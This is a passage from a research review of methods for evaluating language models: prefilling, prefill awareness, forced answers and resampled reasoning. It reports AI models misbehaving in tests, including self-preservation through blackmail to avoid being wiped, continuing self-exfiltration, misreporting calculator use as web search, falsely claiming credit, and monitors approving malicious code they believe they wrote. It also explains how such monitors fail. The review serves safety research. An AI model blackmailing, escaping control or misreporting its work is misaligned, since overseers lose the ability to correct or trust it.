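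The earlier assistant turns in these conversations are off-policy for the newer model. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. Rates of misbehaviour in the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest forecasting error was a factor of 21, for a habit of using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. That error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments. The two sets of conversations also came from different periods, so the factor of 2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's text. Still, it suggests that text from a close relative of the tested model, in an ordinary conversation, has a limited effect on a forecast's accuracy.

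Replay also makes a test harder to recognise. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and at least 98.9 per cent of the cases in every traditional evaluation. However, the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, and GPT-5.2 also wrote the new replies, so the result doesn't show that conversations containing another model's turns would look equally real.

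In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used prefills to find out which topics a model avoids. They started the model's answer as a list of such topics and let the model complete it. Because a prefill can introduce the evaluator's expectations into the answer, they treated each listed topic only as a hypothesis. They then gave the model ordinary requests about the topic without a prefill, and counted the topic only if the model refused at least half of them.

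On Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data, this method found 83 per cent of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model for a list found 77 per cent with fewer prompts, so prefilling added little there. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found topics that are politically sensitive in China and that direct questions had missed.

Rager and colleagues also used a prefill to test whether skipping the reasoning causes DeepSeek to refuse, as suggested by the empty reasoning block in 96 per cent of its refusals. When they prefilled an empty block on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered, it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore not enough to produce a refusal on a harmless topic, though it might still contribute on a sensitive one.

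### Measuring detection and resistance separately

Wang and colleagues define *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from text that someone inserted or edited. Misconduct is a poor test of this ability, because a model that refuses to continue a plan for world domination may have recognised that it didn't write the text, or may just be refusing harmful content. The researchers therefore used 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games.

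Each model answered seven paraphrases of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions where it chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions. Random choices would have left about 24, so most of these preferences are real regularities in the model's policy. The experiment also needed models that accept prefills, which many providers don't allow. Only 23 of 75 combinations of model and provider reliably continued an unfinished assistant turn, and eight models had enough stable preferences to be included.

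The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the two options. It was either unfinished reasoning (*thinking tampering*), the opening words of an answer (*direct-answer tampering*) or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer (*past-round tampering*). In the main runs, the tested model had written this text itself when instructed to argue for the chosen option. Even so, the text was off-policy where it was inserted whenever it argued against the model's usual choice.

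The experiment measured two outcomes. *Resistance* means that the model's final position differed from the inserted one, whether or not the model commented on the change. *Detection* means that the model answered "not me" when asked afterward whether all its earlier text was its own. It had to answer without reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the prefills that opposed its preferences, depending on the kind of tampering, and never disowned an untampered answer. It resisted 48.6 per cent of the time under thinking tampering. The published rates imply roughly this breakdown for thinking tampering, in per cent of trials:

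| | Resisted | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 24 | 11 |
| Did not detect | 25 | 40 |

Detection often occurred without resistance, or resistance without detection, under the other kinds of tampering too. With direct answers, Opus disowned the opening but still went along with it in 28 per cent of trials. With past rounds, it returned to its usual answer without disowning the earlier one in 28 per cent of trials. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.08 across all models, kinds of tampering and directions.

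That low correlation compares rates between conditions, so the two outcomes may still be related within a condition. In the table, Opus resisted in about 69 per cent of the trials where it detected the tampering and 38 per cent of those where it did not. This doesn't show that detection caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered. By then, if the model had resisted, the transcript contradicted itself, which is a clue to the tampering. In one trial, Opus cited such a contradiction, between reasoning that favoured a saltwater aquarium and an answer that chose freshwater.

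### Style, preference and the wording of the question

To find out what each measure responds to, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by 1.7. The other two Claude models were also much more sensitive to style than to preference. For Gemini 3 Flash, style had no effect, but arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

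Resistance depended on preference in all eight models. An opposing prefill multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32, while rephrasing had little consistent effect. Part of the preference effect is built into the measure, since text that already agrees with a model's preference gives it little to resist. More informatively, Opus resisted more often on questions where its original answers had been more consistent across the seven paraphrases, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

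Some models almost never detected the standard prefills, but this doesn't show that they can't detect unusual style. Gemma 3 27B disowned 96 per cent of prefills rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect, but only 1 per cent of those rewritten in capital letters with exclamation marks. More natural prefills are harder to detect. When the model writing the inserted text first saw five of its own ordinary answers as examples, Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0 per cent. Resistance fell too, but by less. Making a prefill more realistic can therefore remove most explicit detection while the model still returns to its usual answer.

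Detection also depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. Opus did worse when the question did not mention prefill attacks and much better when it could reason before answering. Under the strongest elicitation, it detected 95 per cent of cases of tampering with its thinking. A system prompt that warned of possible prefills raised both detection and resistance, but on past rounds it also made Opus abandon untampered answers in 12 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent.

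The reasons Opus gave for its verdicts make the 95 per cent less impressive. For Claude models, the inserted reasoning appeared in a visible block in the answer. Opus rarely writes such a block in reply to a casual question, and it cited this kind of odd structure in 97 per cent of the cases where it detected tampered thinking. The block may not fully explain the detections, since the untampered answers printed in the paper contain it too. Opus's stated reasons may also be unreliable, as Llama's seemed to be in G. and Lindsey's patching experiments.

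### Detection without a prompt

A model that can detect a prefill when asked rarely mentions it otherwise. Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from other sources, and tested 14 models on them. When asked how likely a given turn was to have come from a different source, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below chance. When asked only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its continuations.

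In one of these conversations, an irrelevant passage about a software tool replaced a turn in the middle of a discussion of Holocaust denial. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 per cent when asked. When told only to continue, it went on with the discussion as though the passage weren't there. A model's failure to mention a prefill is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect one.

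These conversations came from public datasets, so the tested models had not written the original turns either. The AUROC measures how well a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit its neighbours, not how well it recognises its own writing. The low rate of spontaneous comments has the same limitation, but other work agrees with it. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues found that the ability to notice prefilled turns was shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely visible in normal conversation. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about altered reasoning in a 2025 post, *Current LLMs Seem to Rarely Detect CoT Tampering*.

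High stakes make models resist tampering more often but don't help them detect it. Wang and colleagues repeated the preference experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. When Opus 4.5's thinking was tampered with, its resistance rose from 48.7 to 86.8 per cent. Its balanced accuracy at detection, the average of its accuracy on tampered and untampered text, fell from 67.2 to 52.7 per cent, where 50 is chance. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or called the inserted text its own mistake, and it almost never attributed the text to anyone else.

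### Confounds in agent transcripts

In the misalignment-continuation test, Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 after each continuation whether it had written the earlier messages, and for 88 per cent of the transcripts it correctly said it had not. But there is no figure for how often Opus falsely denies writing its own messages (the false-positive rate). If it would also deny writing 88 per cent of its own misconduct, its denials would not be evidence of who wrote the text. Measuring that rate would require transcripts of serious misconduct by Opus itself, and evaluators prefill because they don't have them.

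Benign transcripts don't have this problem, because every model can produce its own. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts of models fixing software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench, along with chats and agent tasks generated by the auditing tool Petri. They asked models which transcripts were theirs, wording the question four different ways. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Model and transcripts | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Detailed description of prefilling |
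|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80.0 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54.3 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41.0 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3 | 55.2 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | 49.8 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.9 |

Opus 4.5 detected prefills well on bug fixes but near chance on chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Letting the model reason first helped Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench but eliminated Opus 4.5's success there, even though reasoning had helped Opus 4.5 with the preference questions. A general sense of authorship should not depend this much on the kind of transcript or on whether the model reasons first. A detection rate measured with one wording on one kind of transcript is therefore weak evidence of a model's prefill awareness in another evaluation.

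Some of the cues that shifted attributions had nothing to do with authorship. For example, the hidden Inspect tags shifted Opus 4.5's attributions by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on SWE-bench. Other models tended to claim good work as their own. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it took credit for the fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process".

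In one analysis, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all SWE-bench transcripts, including most of its own successful fixes. These biases matter for interpreting the 88 per cent, because a model that is quick to disown transcripts, or that claims only successful ones, could disown a transcript of sabotage without detecting any text it didn't write.

### Judging an action in one's own turn

Authorship can affect a model's judgement even when nobody asks the model who wrote the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to rate actions such as code changes and emails as more correct or less risky when the actions appear in the assistant's turn than when a user presents them in a new conversation. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus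 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Telling the model outright that it had written the text had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when the action in its turn came from a person or another model. Still, part of the experiment suggests that prefilled text can sometimes work like a model's own. Khullar and colleagues recorded models' own code and put it back into the conversation as an earlier assistant turn. Ratings then separated working code from failing code less well than when the user presented the code, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.99. This is what we would expect from the argument from identical tokens.

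The comparison of authors is less controlled than the comparison of turns. In the paper's main illustration, GPT-5 rates its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code in the other, so the conditions differ in which model is rating as well as in whether it wrote the code. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about a common practice. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions from other sources, then deploy it to review its own actions. The test may show no bias, which would make the monitor look more reliable than it is.

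### What resistance and compliance are evidence of

The preference experiment allows a rough estimate of how strongly each response indicates a model's preference, because the researchers knew the models' usual answers in advance. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether Opus 4.5 prefers indie games or blockbusters, and inserts reasoning in favour of blockbusters. If Opus prefers indie games, it will resist the inserted reasoning about 49 per cent of the time. If it prefers blockbusters, the regression results imply that it will resist only about 3 per cent of the time. Resistance is some 17 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Compliance is much weaker evidence, because it is only 1.9 times as likely if Opus prefers blockbusters (about 97 per cent) as if it prefers indie games (51 per cent).

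Compliance with a prefilled opening is weak evidence that the model agrees with it, because much of what a language model does is continue text consistently. In the trials where Opus kept to an inserted opening and then disowned it, its later answer counts against reading its compliance as agreement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a related problem. Once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of its developer's control, it generally continued, which Anthropic described as "over-deference" to a past instance of the model. This result shows how the model acts once it is in that position, but not that it would have started copying itself or had any such aim before the evaluator wrote one for it.

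Resistance to a prefill is good evidence that the model has a stable preference, in the sense that it behaves consistently. It is weaker evidence about the model's internal state while it was reading the prefill. The question is still in the context, so the model can answer it afresh after a fabricated earlier reply, without having kept its original preference active in the meantime. In safety tests, a model may also resist because it recognised the prefill or the test. A model that declines to continue a staged theft passes the test, but this predicts its conduct in a real theft only if it would also decline when nothing looked staged.

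Better controls would narrow this gap. Evaluators can replay a model's own harmless transcripts through the same software, ask the same questions about authorship, and check the raw requests for stray tags. A control for misconduct is harder to obtain, but milder misbehaviour could partly substitute for it. Models leak documents in Khullar and colleagues' simulations, and GPT-5.4 passed off calculator use as web search in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Evaluators could show a model its own cases and similar ones from other models, then compare how often it denies writing each kind and how often it continues the behaviour.

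## Truncated reasoning and forced answers

A forced answer is the answer a model gives after a researcher cuts off its reasoning with a very short prefill. The model wrote everything before the cut, so only the early stop and the prefilled words that prompt an answer are off-policy. Several studies have used this method to argue that models settle on an answer long before they stop reasoning. That conclusion requires the model to have already settled on the answer before the cut. The model might instead produce the answer because the researcher asks for one.

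### The procedure and its origin

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual steps. The model first answers a question normally, producing a complete trace of n reasoning sentences, R₁ to Rₙ. The researcher keeps the question and the sentences up to Rᵢ, appends the marker that ends the thinking section, and adds a stub such as the opening of an answer line. Whatever the model writes next is the forced answer Aᵢ. If the question is multiple-choice, the next-token distribution gives a probability for every option, so the researcher doesn't need to sample. Repeating this for every i gives a trajectory from A₀, the answer with no reasoning, to Aₙ.

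Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice tests, and cut each chain of thought after each sentence in turn. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, Lanham and colleagues took the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was already inevitable. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

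Reasoning that changed answers did not always improve them. On LogiQA, a logic test, answers depended on the reasoning more than on any other test except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raised the concern that larger models may already hold in their weights the knowledge that the reasoning would supply. Such a model would give the same answer with or without the reasoning, so its reasoning would be classified as post hoc in an early answering test even if the model used it in a full run.

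### Early answers on easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. It studied two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

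For R1, the stub closed the thinking section and opened a line of structured output, so that the next token should be a letter from A to D. The second method trained a probe on activations from partial traces to predict the model's final answer. The third used a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and returned either the letter that reasoning pointed to or "N/A".

On the easy questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative because the text still reads like deliberation after the answer can be decoded. On the hard questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually. To summarise the contrast, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference between the slopes.

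| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures compare rates of improvement, not levels of accuracy, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figures on hard questions are more than half of those on easy ones. The monitor may also lag partly because it was instructed to return "N/A" unless the text gave a clear sign of the model's leaning.

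Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, makes clear in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" does not imply deceit. The practical claim is that much of the reasoning on easy questions is unnecessary. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and kept about 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, the same threshold saved 33 per cent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

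Datta and colleagues report that, averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The tasks differ so much that the average describes none of them well. The forced answer changed in about 81 per cent of problems with numerical answers, 41 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 2 per cent of cases where the model had to pick a software tool.

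The 32 per cent figure also appears to refer to smoothed trajectories, which count an answer only after it has persisted for several sentences. Without smoothing, the published rates average 37 per cent by query and 43 per cent by task. On numerical problems, smoothing reduced the average number of answer changes per trace from 7.15 to 1.64. Datta and colleagues regard the brief changes as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to decide when to stop. But a forced answer that changes from one sentence to the next looks less like a readout of a stored decision.

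Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made EF-32B, a model for predicting news events, answer without reasoning by inserting an empty thinking section and the opening of an answer. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67 per cent of test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of questions in two further sets. Free reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points, and the model's stated confidence was nearly the same with or without it.

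Free runs also disagree with each other, so the 67 per cent agreement between forced and free answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often free runs agree. Sarfati and colleagues found that in a smaller model, EF-8B, the share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 per cent as they raised the sampling temperature. If EF-32B varies as much, ordinary randomness could account for much of the disagreement between forced and free answers, and the case for early commitment would be stronger than it looks from the 67 per cent. However, agreement alone doesn't show that the model kept an early answer and wrote its reasoning around it, because in the free run it could have worked out the same answer again from the same news articles.

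### Replacing the activations of the reasoning

A pilot study took a more direct approach to whether answers depend on the written reasoning. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026), the researchers let a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters process a question together with its reasoning. They then replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If D is the fall from patching the reasoning and K the fall from the control, the influence of the reasoning is

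max(0, D − K) / (D + K)

If patching the reasoning causes a drop of 3 nats and the control causes a drop of 1, the influence is 0.5. On the eight items in the pilot, influence was zero for both factual questions, at most 0.125 for arithmetic, and reached 0.56 for one logic problem. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.375, which does not match its table.) Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass their reasoning.

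Eight items and one very small model can't support a general claim. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that patching the reasoning did nothing or that the control did at least as much damage. The paper reports large control effects for two of the items that scored zero. The reference answers were also improbable before any patching. If the logarithms are natural, the model gave the most likely one a probability of about 1 in 220,000 as a complete string, so the measure may provide little evidence about the answer the model would have written itself. The results still broadly agree with the other studies, with factual questions depending least on the reasoning.

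### Answers made on demand

To produce a forced answer, the model runs a few more forward passes after its reasoning is cut off. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that these passes let the model combine information from the earlier text. As with the prefilled "I chose B because", the model could therefore form an answer after the cut that it did not have before.

Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra tokens without content seem to have added little problem-solving ability, at least in that 2023 model. But a stub only needs to make the model choose one of the candidates the text has already suggested, not help it solve the problem.

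The best evidence that this happens comes from Mo, Zhao and Geng's *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026). They saved complete traces from two reasoning models on mathematics problems, cut them at many points, and forced an answer at each point with two differently worded stubs. The two stubs produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16 per cent in the final third. Since the tokens before the cut were identical, the difference must have arisen at the stub. Across all positions, the two stubs were correct almost equally often, so neither wording was simply worse. When the two answers differ, at most one can be an answer the model had already settled on.

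A model can give the same forced answer many times in a row without having settled on it. In one trace, the forced answer was 37 at ten successive checks, but the model later reached the correct answer, 46. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in only about a quarter of the cases and had not converged on an answer in 57 per cent. They attributed the rest to artefacts of the output format.

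The model may also keep reasoning after the stub. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) limited intermediate answers to 16 tokens and excluded outputs in which the model resumed its calculation instead of answering. Without such a rule, a study could mistake an answer reached through a few more steps of reasoning for one that was already available when the reasoning was cut off.

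Model size also matters. Boppana and colleagues repeated their comparison on MMLU with smaller, distilled versions of R1, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, but the accuracy of forced answers stayed roughly flat, and at 14B and 32B it fell in the second half. The researchers suggest that the prompt causes this, because ending the reasoning abruptly takes the model off-policy, and small models handle that badly.

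Part of this gap may also arise because the probe is trained to predict the final answer, whereas a forced answer gives the model's guess at the cut. A probe could therefore do better in the middle of a trace even if the stub worked perfectly. Near the end, though, the gap should close, because the model is about to stop by itself and the end-of-thinking marker is no longer off-policy. Forced answers that get worse late in the trace are hard to explain except as an effect of the prompt. Researchers can therefore check any stub by cutting after the last sentence, where the forced answer should almost always match the answer the model actually gave.

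### What a probe's prediction means

A probe doesn't need the stub, because it reads the activations from before the model is asked for an answer. But it may predict the final answer even when the model hasn't settled on one. If a model usually answers a kind of question correctly, anything in the activations that helps identify the correct option also helps predict the model's choice.

Boppana and colleagues trained a probe that takes a learned weighted average over all the tokens so far, and it reached 88 per cent accuracy on MMLU. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached only 32 per cent, where guessing gives 25. They conclude that the answer is not available at every token and that the model updates its belief at particular ones. The first probe may also have combined clues from several tokens that the model had not yet combined itself.

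The researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it performed near chance. This shows that the probe can't learn arbitrary answers, but random labels are unrelated to the questions, so the control doesn't rule out that the probe infers the likely answer from the question. A stronger test would use several traces for the same question that end in different answers. A probe that relies only on the question would predict the same answer for all of them, while one that reads the state of the particular run should tell them apart.

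There is some evidence that the probe's predictions reflect the particular run and not just the question. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent throughout. Those traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and corrections per step as the others. But easy questions could produce both high confidence and few corrections, and Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link within individual traces between the corrections and shifts in the probe's prediction.

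In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's answer from the last token before the reasoning starts, using five chat models of up to 9 billion parameters. On three tasks, including judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The researchers think the probes probably detected general concepts such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer, rather than a feature meaning "my answer is A".

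Adding the probe's direction to the activations often flipped the answer, so the direction has some influence. However, the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote its final answer, so the flips don't show that a decision made before the reasoning carried through to the end. The method also had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

### Resampling from the same cut

Neither a probe nor a forced answer directly measures where the model would end up if nobody interrupted it. The researcher can estimate that by cutting the trace at the same place and letting the model continue thinking, many times over. (*Thought Branches* and *Thought Anchors* (2025) also use resampling to test the importance of single sentences.) Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the quantity formally. For a question q, reasoning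 r up to the cut, and possible continuations c, the probability of ending with answer a is

P(a | q, r) = Σ P(c | q, r) × P(a | q, r, c)

with the sum taken over all continuations. Apart from the effect of the stub, a forced answer uses only one term of this sum, the one in which the model stops thinking immediately. In the middle of a trace that term may have very little weight. If the model had a probability of 0.001 of stopping at the cut, the other 99.9 per cent of its possible continuations have no effect on the forced answer.

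Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured both quantities at the same cuts. They call the probability that the forced answer is correct the *commitment*, and the probability that the eventual answer is correct the *verdict*. The terms are not standard. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses "commitment" for the share of resampled continuations that end with the same answer as the original run, which is closer to Zhou and colleagues' verdict.

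A model's forced answer can differ greatly from the answer it reaches if allowed to continue reasoning. At 90 points where a small reasoning model's forced answer was correct, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that there was an error and giving a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2 per cent of the time and gave that wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time. When allowed to continue thinking, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as without the inserted sentence. Someone who saw only the forced answers would have concluded that the insertion usually changed the model's final answer.

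Without a misleading hint, a model whose forced answer is correct usually keeps that answer as it continues reasoning. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of 379 points at which the forced answer was correct. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the answer. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found a similar pattern at points where a small Qwen model wrote a phrase expressing doubt, such as "Wait". When the forced answer was already correct, the check that followed left it unchanged 97 per cent of the time.

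Wrong forced answers are much less stable. Mo and colleagues looked at the first point in each trace where several forced answers in a row agreed. That answer was correct in 27.5 per cent of cases, although 85.2 per cent of the same traces ended correctly. Early commitment therefore describes questions the model gets right from the start better than those it has to work out.

Resampling also shows that models commit to an answer later on some tasks. On problems with several valid solutions, *Many Solutions, One Answer* measured the point in the reasoning at which 90 per cent of continuations first reached the original run's answer. The median was 80 per cent of the way through for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and between 40 and 70 per cent for the other two models, depending on the setting. Agreement with the original answer rose most clearly, by 11 to 44 points, when the model first tried out a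 specific assignment of values. These results don't contradict the findings on recall questions, because a model has less reason to favour one answer before it starts when many are acceptable.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that an exact forecast of the eventual outcome has no predictable trend, because any expected rise would already be included in the current forecast. The remaining reasoning could therefore still change the answer even when a probe steadily predicts a correct ending. For example, two traces can each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly while their current answers are correct 75 and 25 per cent of the time. Stopping now would raise accuracy for the first trace and lower it for the second, but the forecast is the same for both.

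Their work also shows that plots of forced-answer accuracy against the number of tokens can mislead. Such plots usually include only the traces still running at each point, and traces on easy questions finish first. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among a 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points in the traces that kept running, but the loss of finished traces, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 16.8 points. Boppana and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring position as a share of each trace's length, so every trace counts at every point.

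### When the forced and eventual answers differ

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a four-option question in ten steps of reasoning. A researcher cuts the trace after step six and makes the model answer immediately. The researcher also lets the model continue reasoning from the same point 100 times.

| Measurement after step six | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each forced answer | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
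| Share of 100 resampled endings | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The forced answer is evidence that if someone stops this trace after step six and uses this stub, the model will probably answer B. If other stubs also favour B, the researcher can call it the model's *current best guess*, the answer it would choose given the reasoning so far. But this doesn't show that the model had chosen B before the stub was added. The researcher also can't dismiss steps seven to ten as being only for show, because most continuations end with a different answer.

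The resampled endings show that the model's eventual answer is probably C (81 per cent of 100 samples, with a margin of error of about 8 points). They are a better guide than the forced answer to what the model will do in normal use, because the only intervention is to run it again from text it wrote itself. They don't show that C was present in the activations after step six. The model may usually check its units in step seven and find that B is impossible. C would then be predictable after step six because the check is likely, even though the model hasn't done it yet. Moving the cut to just after step seven would test this. If the forced answer then changes to C, the check probably changed the model's best guess.

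Stopping early, after step six, lowers the chance of a correct answer from 81 to 20 per cent if the correct option is C, but raises it from 14 to 70 per cent if the correct option is B.

A researcher needs separate evidence to claim that the activations already held the answer at the cut (a *stored answer*). Suppose a probe applied before the stub gives C a probability of 0.8. A good forecast of the ending should give the same probability, so the probe may be detecting a stored C or only signs that the model is heading towards C. The researcher could test whether the probe distinguishes this trace from others on the same question that end in B. To show that the model uses the information, they would also need to apply Harding's test by removing that information from the activations and seeing whether fewer continuations end in C.

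If 95 of the 100 endings had been B, matching the forced answer, stopping early would rarely change the answer. Even then, the model might not have stored B at step six, because it could work B out afresh each time from the same six steps.

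## Edited reasoning compared with resampled reasoning

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows what it would answer at that point, but not what the latest sentence contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers have usually edited the reasoning by inserting a sentence, deleting one or replacing one with a mistake, then checked whether the outcome changed. Macar and colleagues argue that such edits can understate how much the reasoning matters, because models often ignore or correct text they would not have written. They use resampling instead. To test the effect of doubt, for example, they have the model write its next sentence many times and keep a version that expresses doubt.

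### Inserted sentences in a blackmail scenario

The comparison used a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed to provoke misconduct. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Kyle, the new chief technology officer, plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm, and other messages show that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

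Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence. They then chose the five positions in each trace where the existing sentence had the most influence, and inserted sentences that might deter blackmail or, in a companion scenario, whistleblowing. Each inserted sentence introduced an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question.

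The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' reasoning and from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those whose embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning) were close to the intended idea.

The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects. They cut blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100 per cent for some targets, though reductions that large were not typical. The pattern was similar at random positions.

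The immediate effects differed much less. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table gives the percentages, including those from a parallel test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
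|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others, but the model ignored them less than half as often, which is a clearer difference. The order partly reverses in mathematics, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least.

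The local measure records whether the plan changed but not what it changed to, so it can miss a large difference in outcomes. In one published example, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode. The model dropped the passcode and considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour. The measure counts this as a change of plan, but the change moves the model towards exposing the affair. A model can also switch plans for a sentence or two and then return to its first one.

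### Error correction or different content

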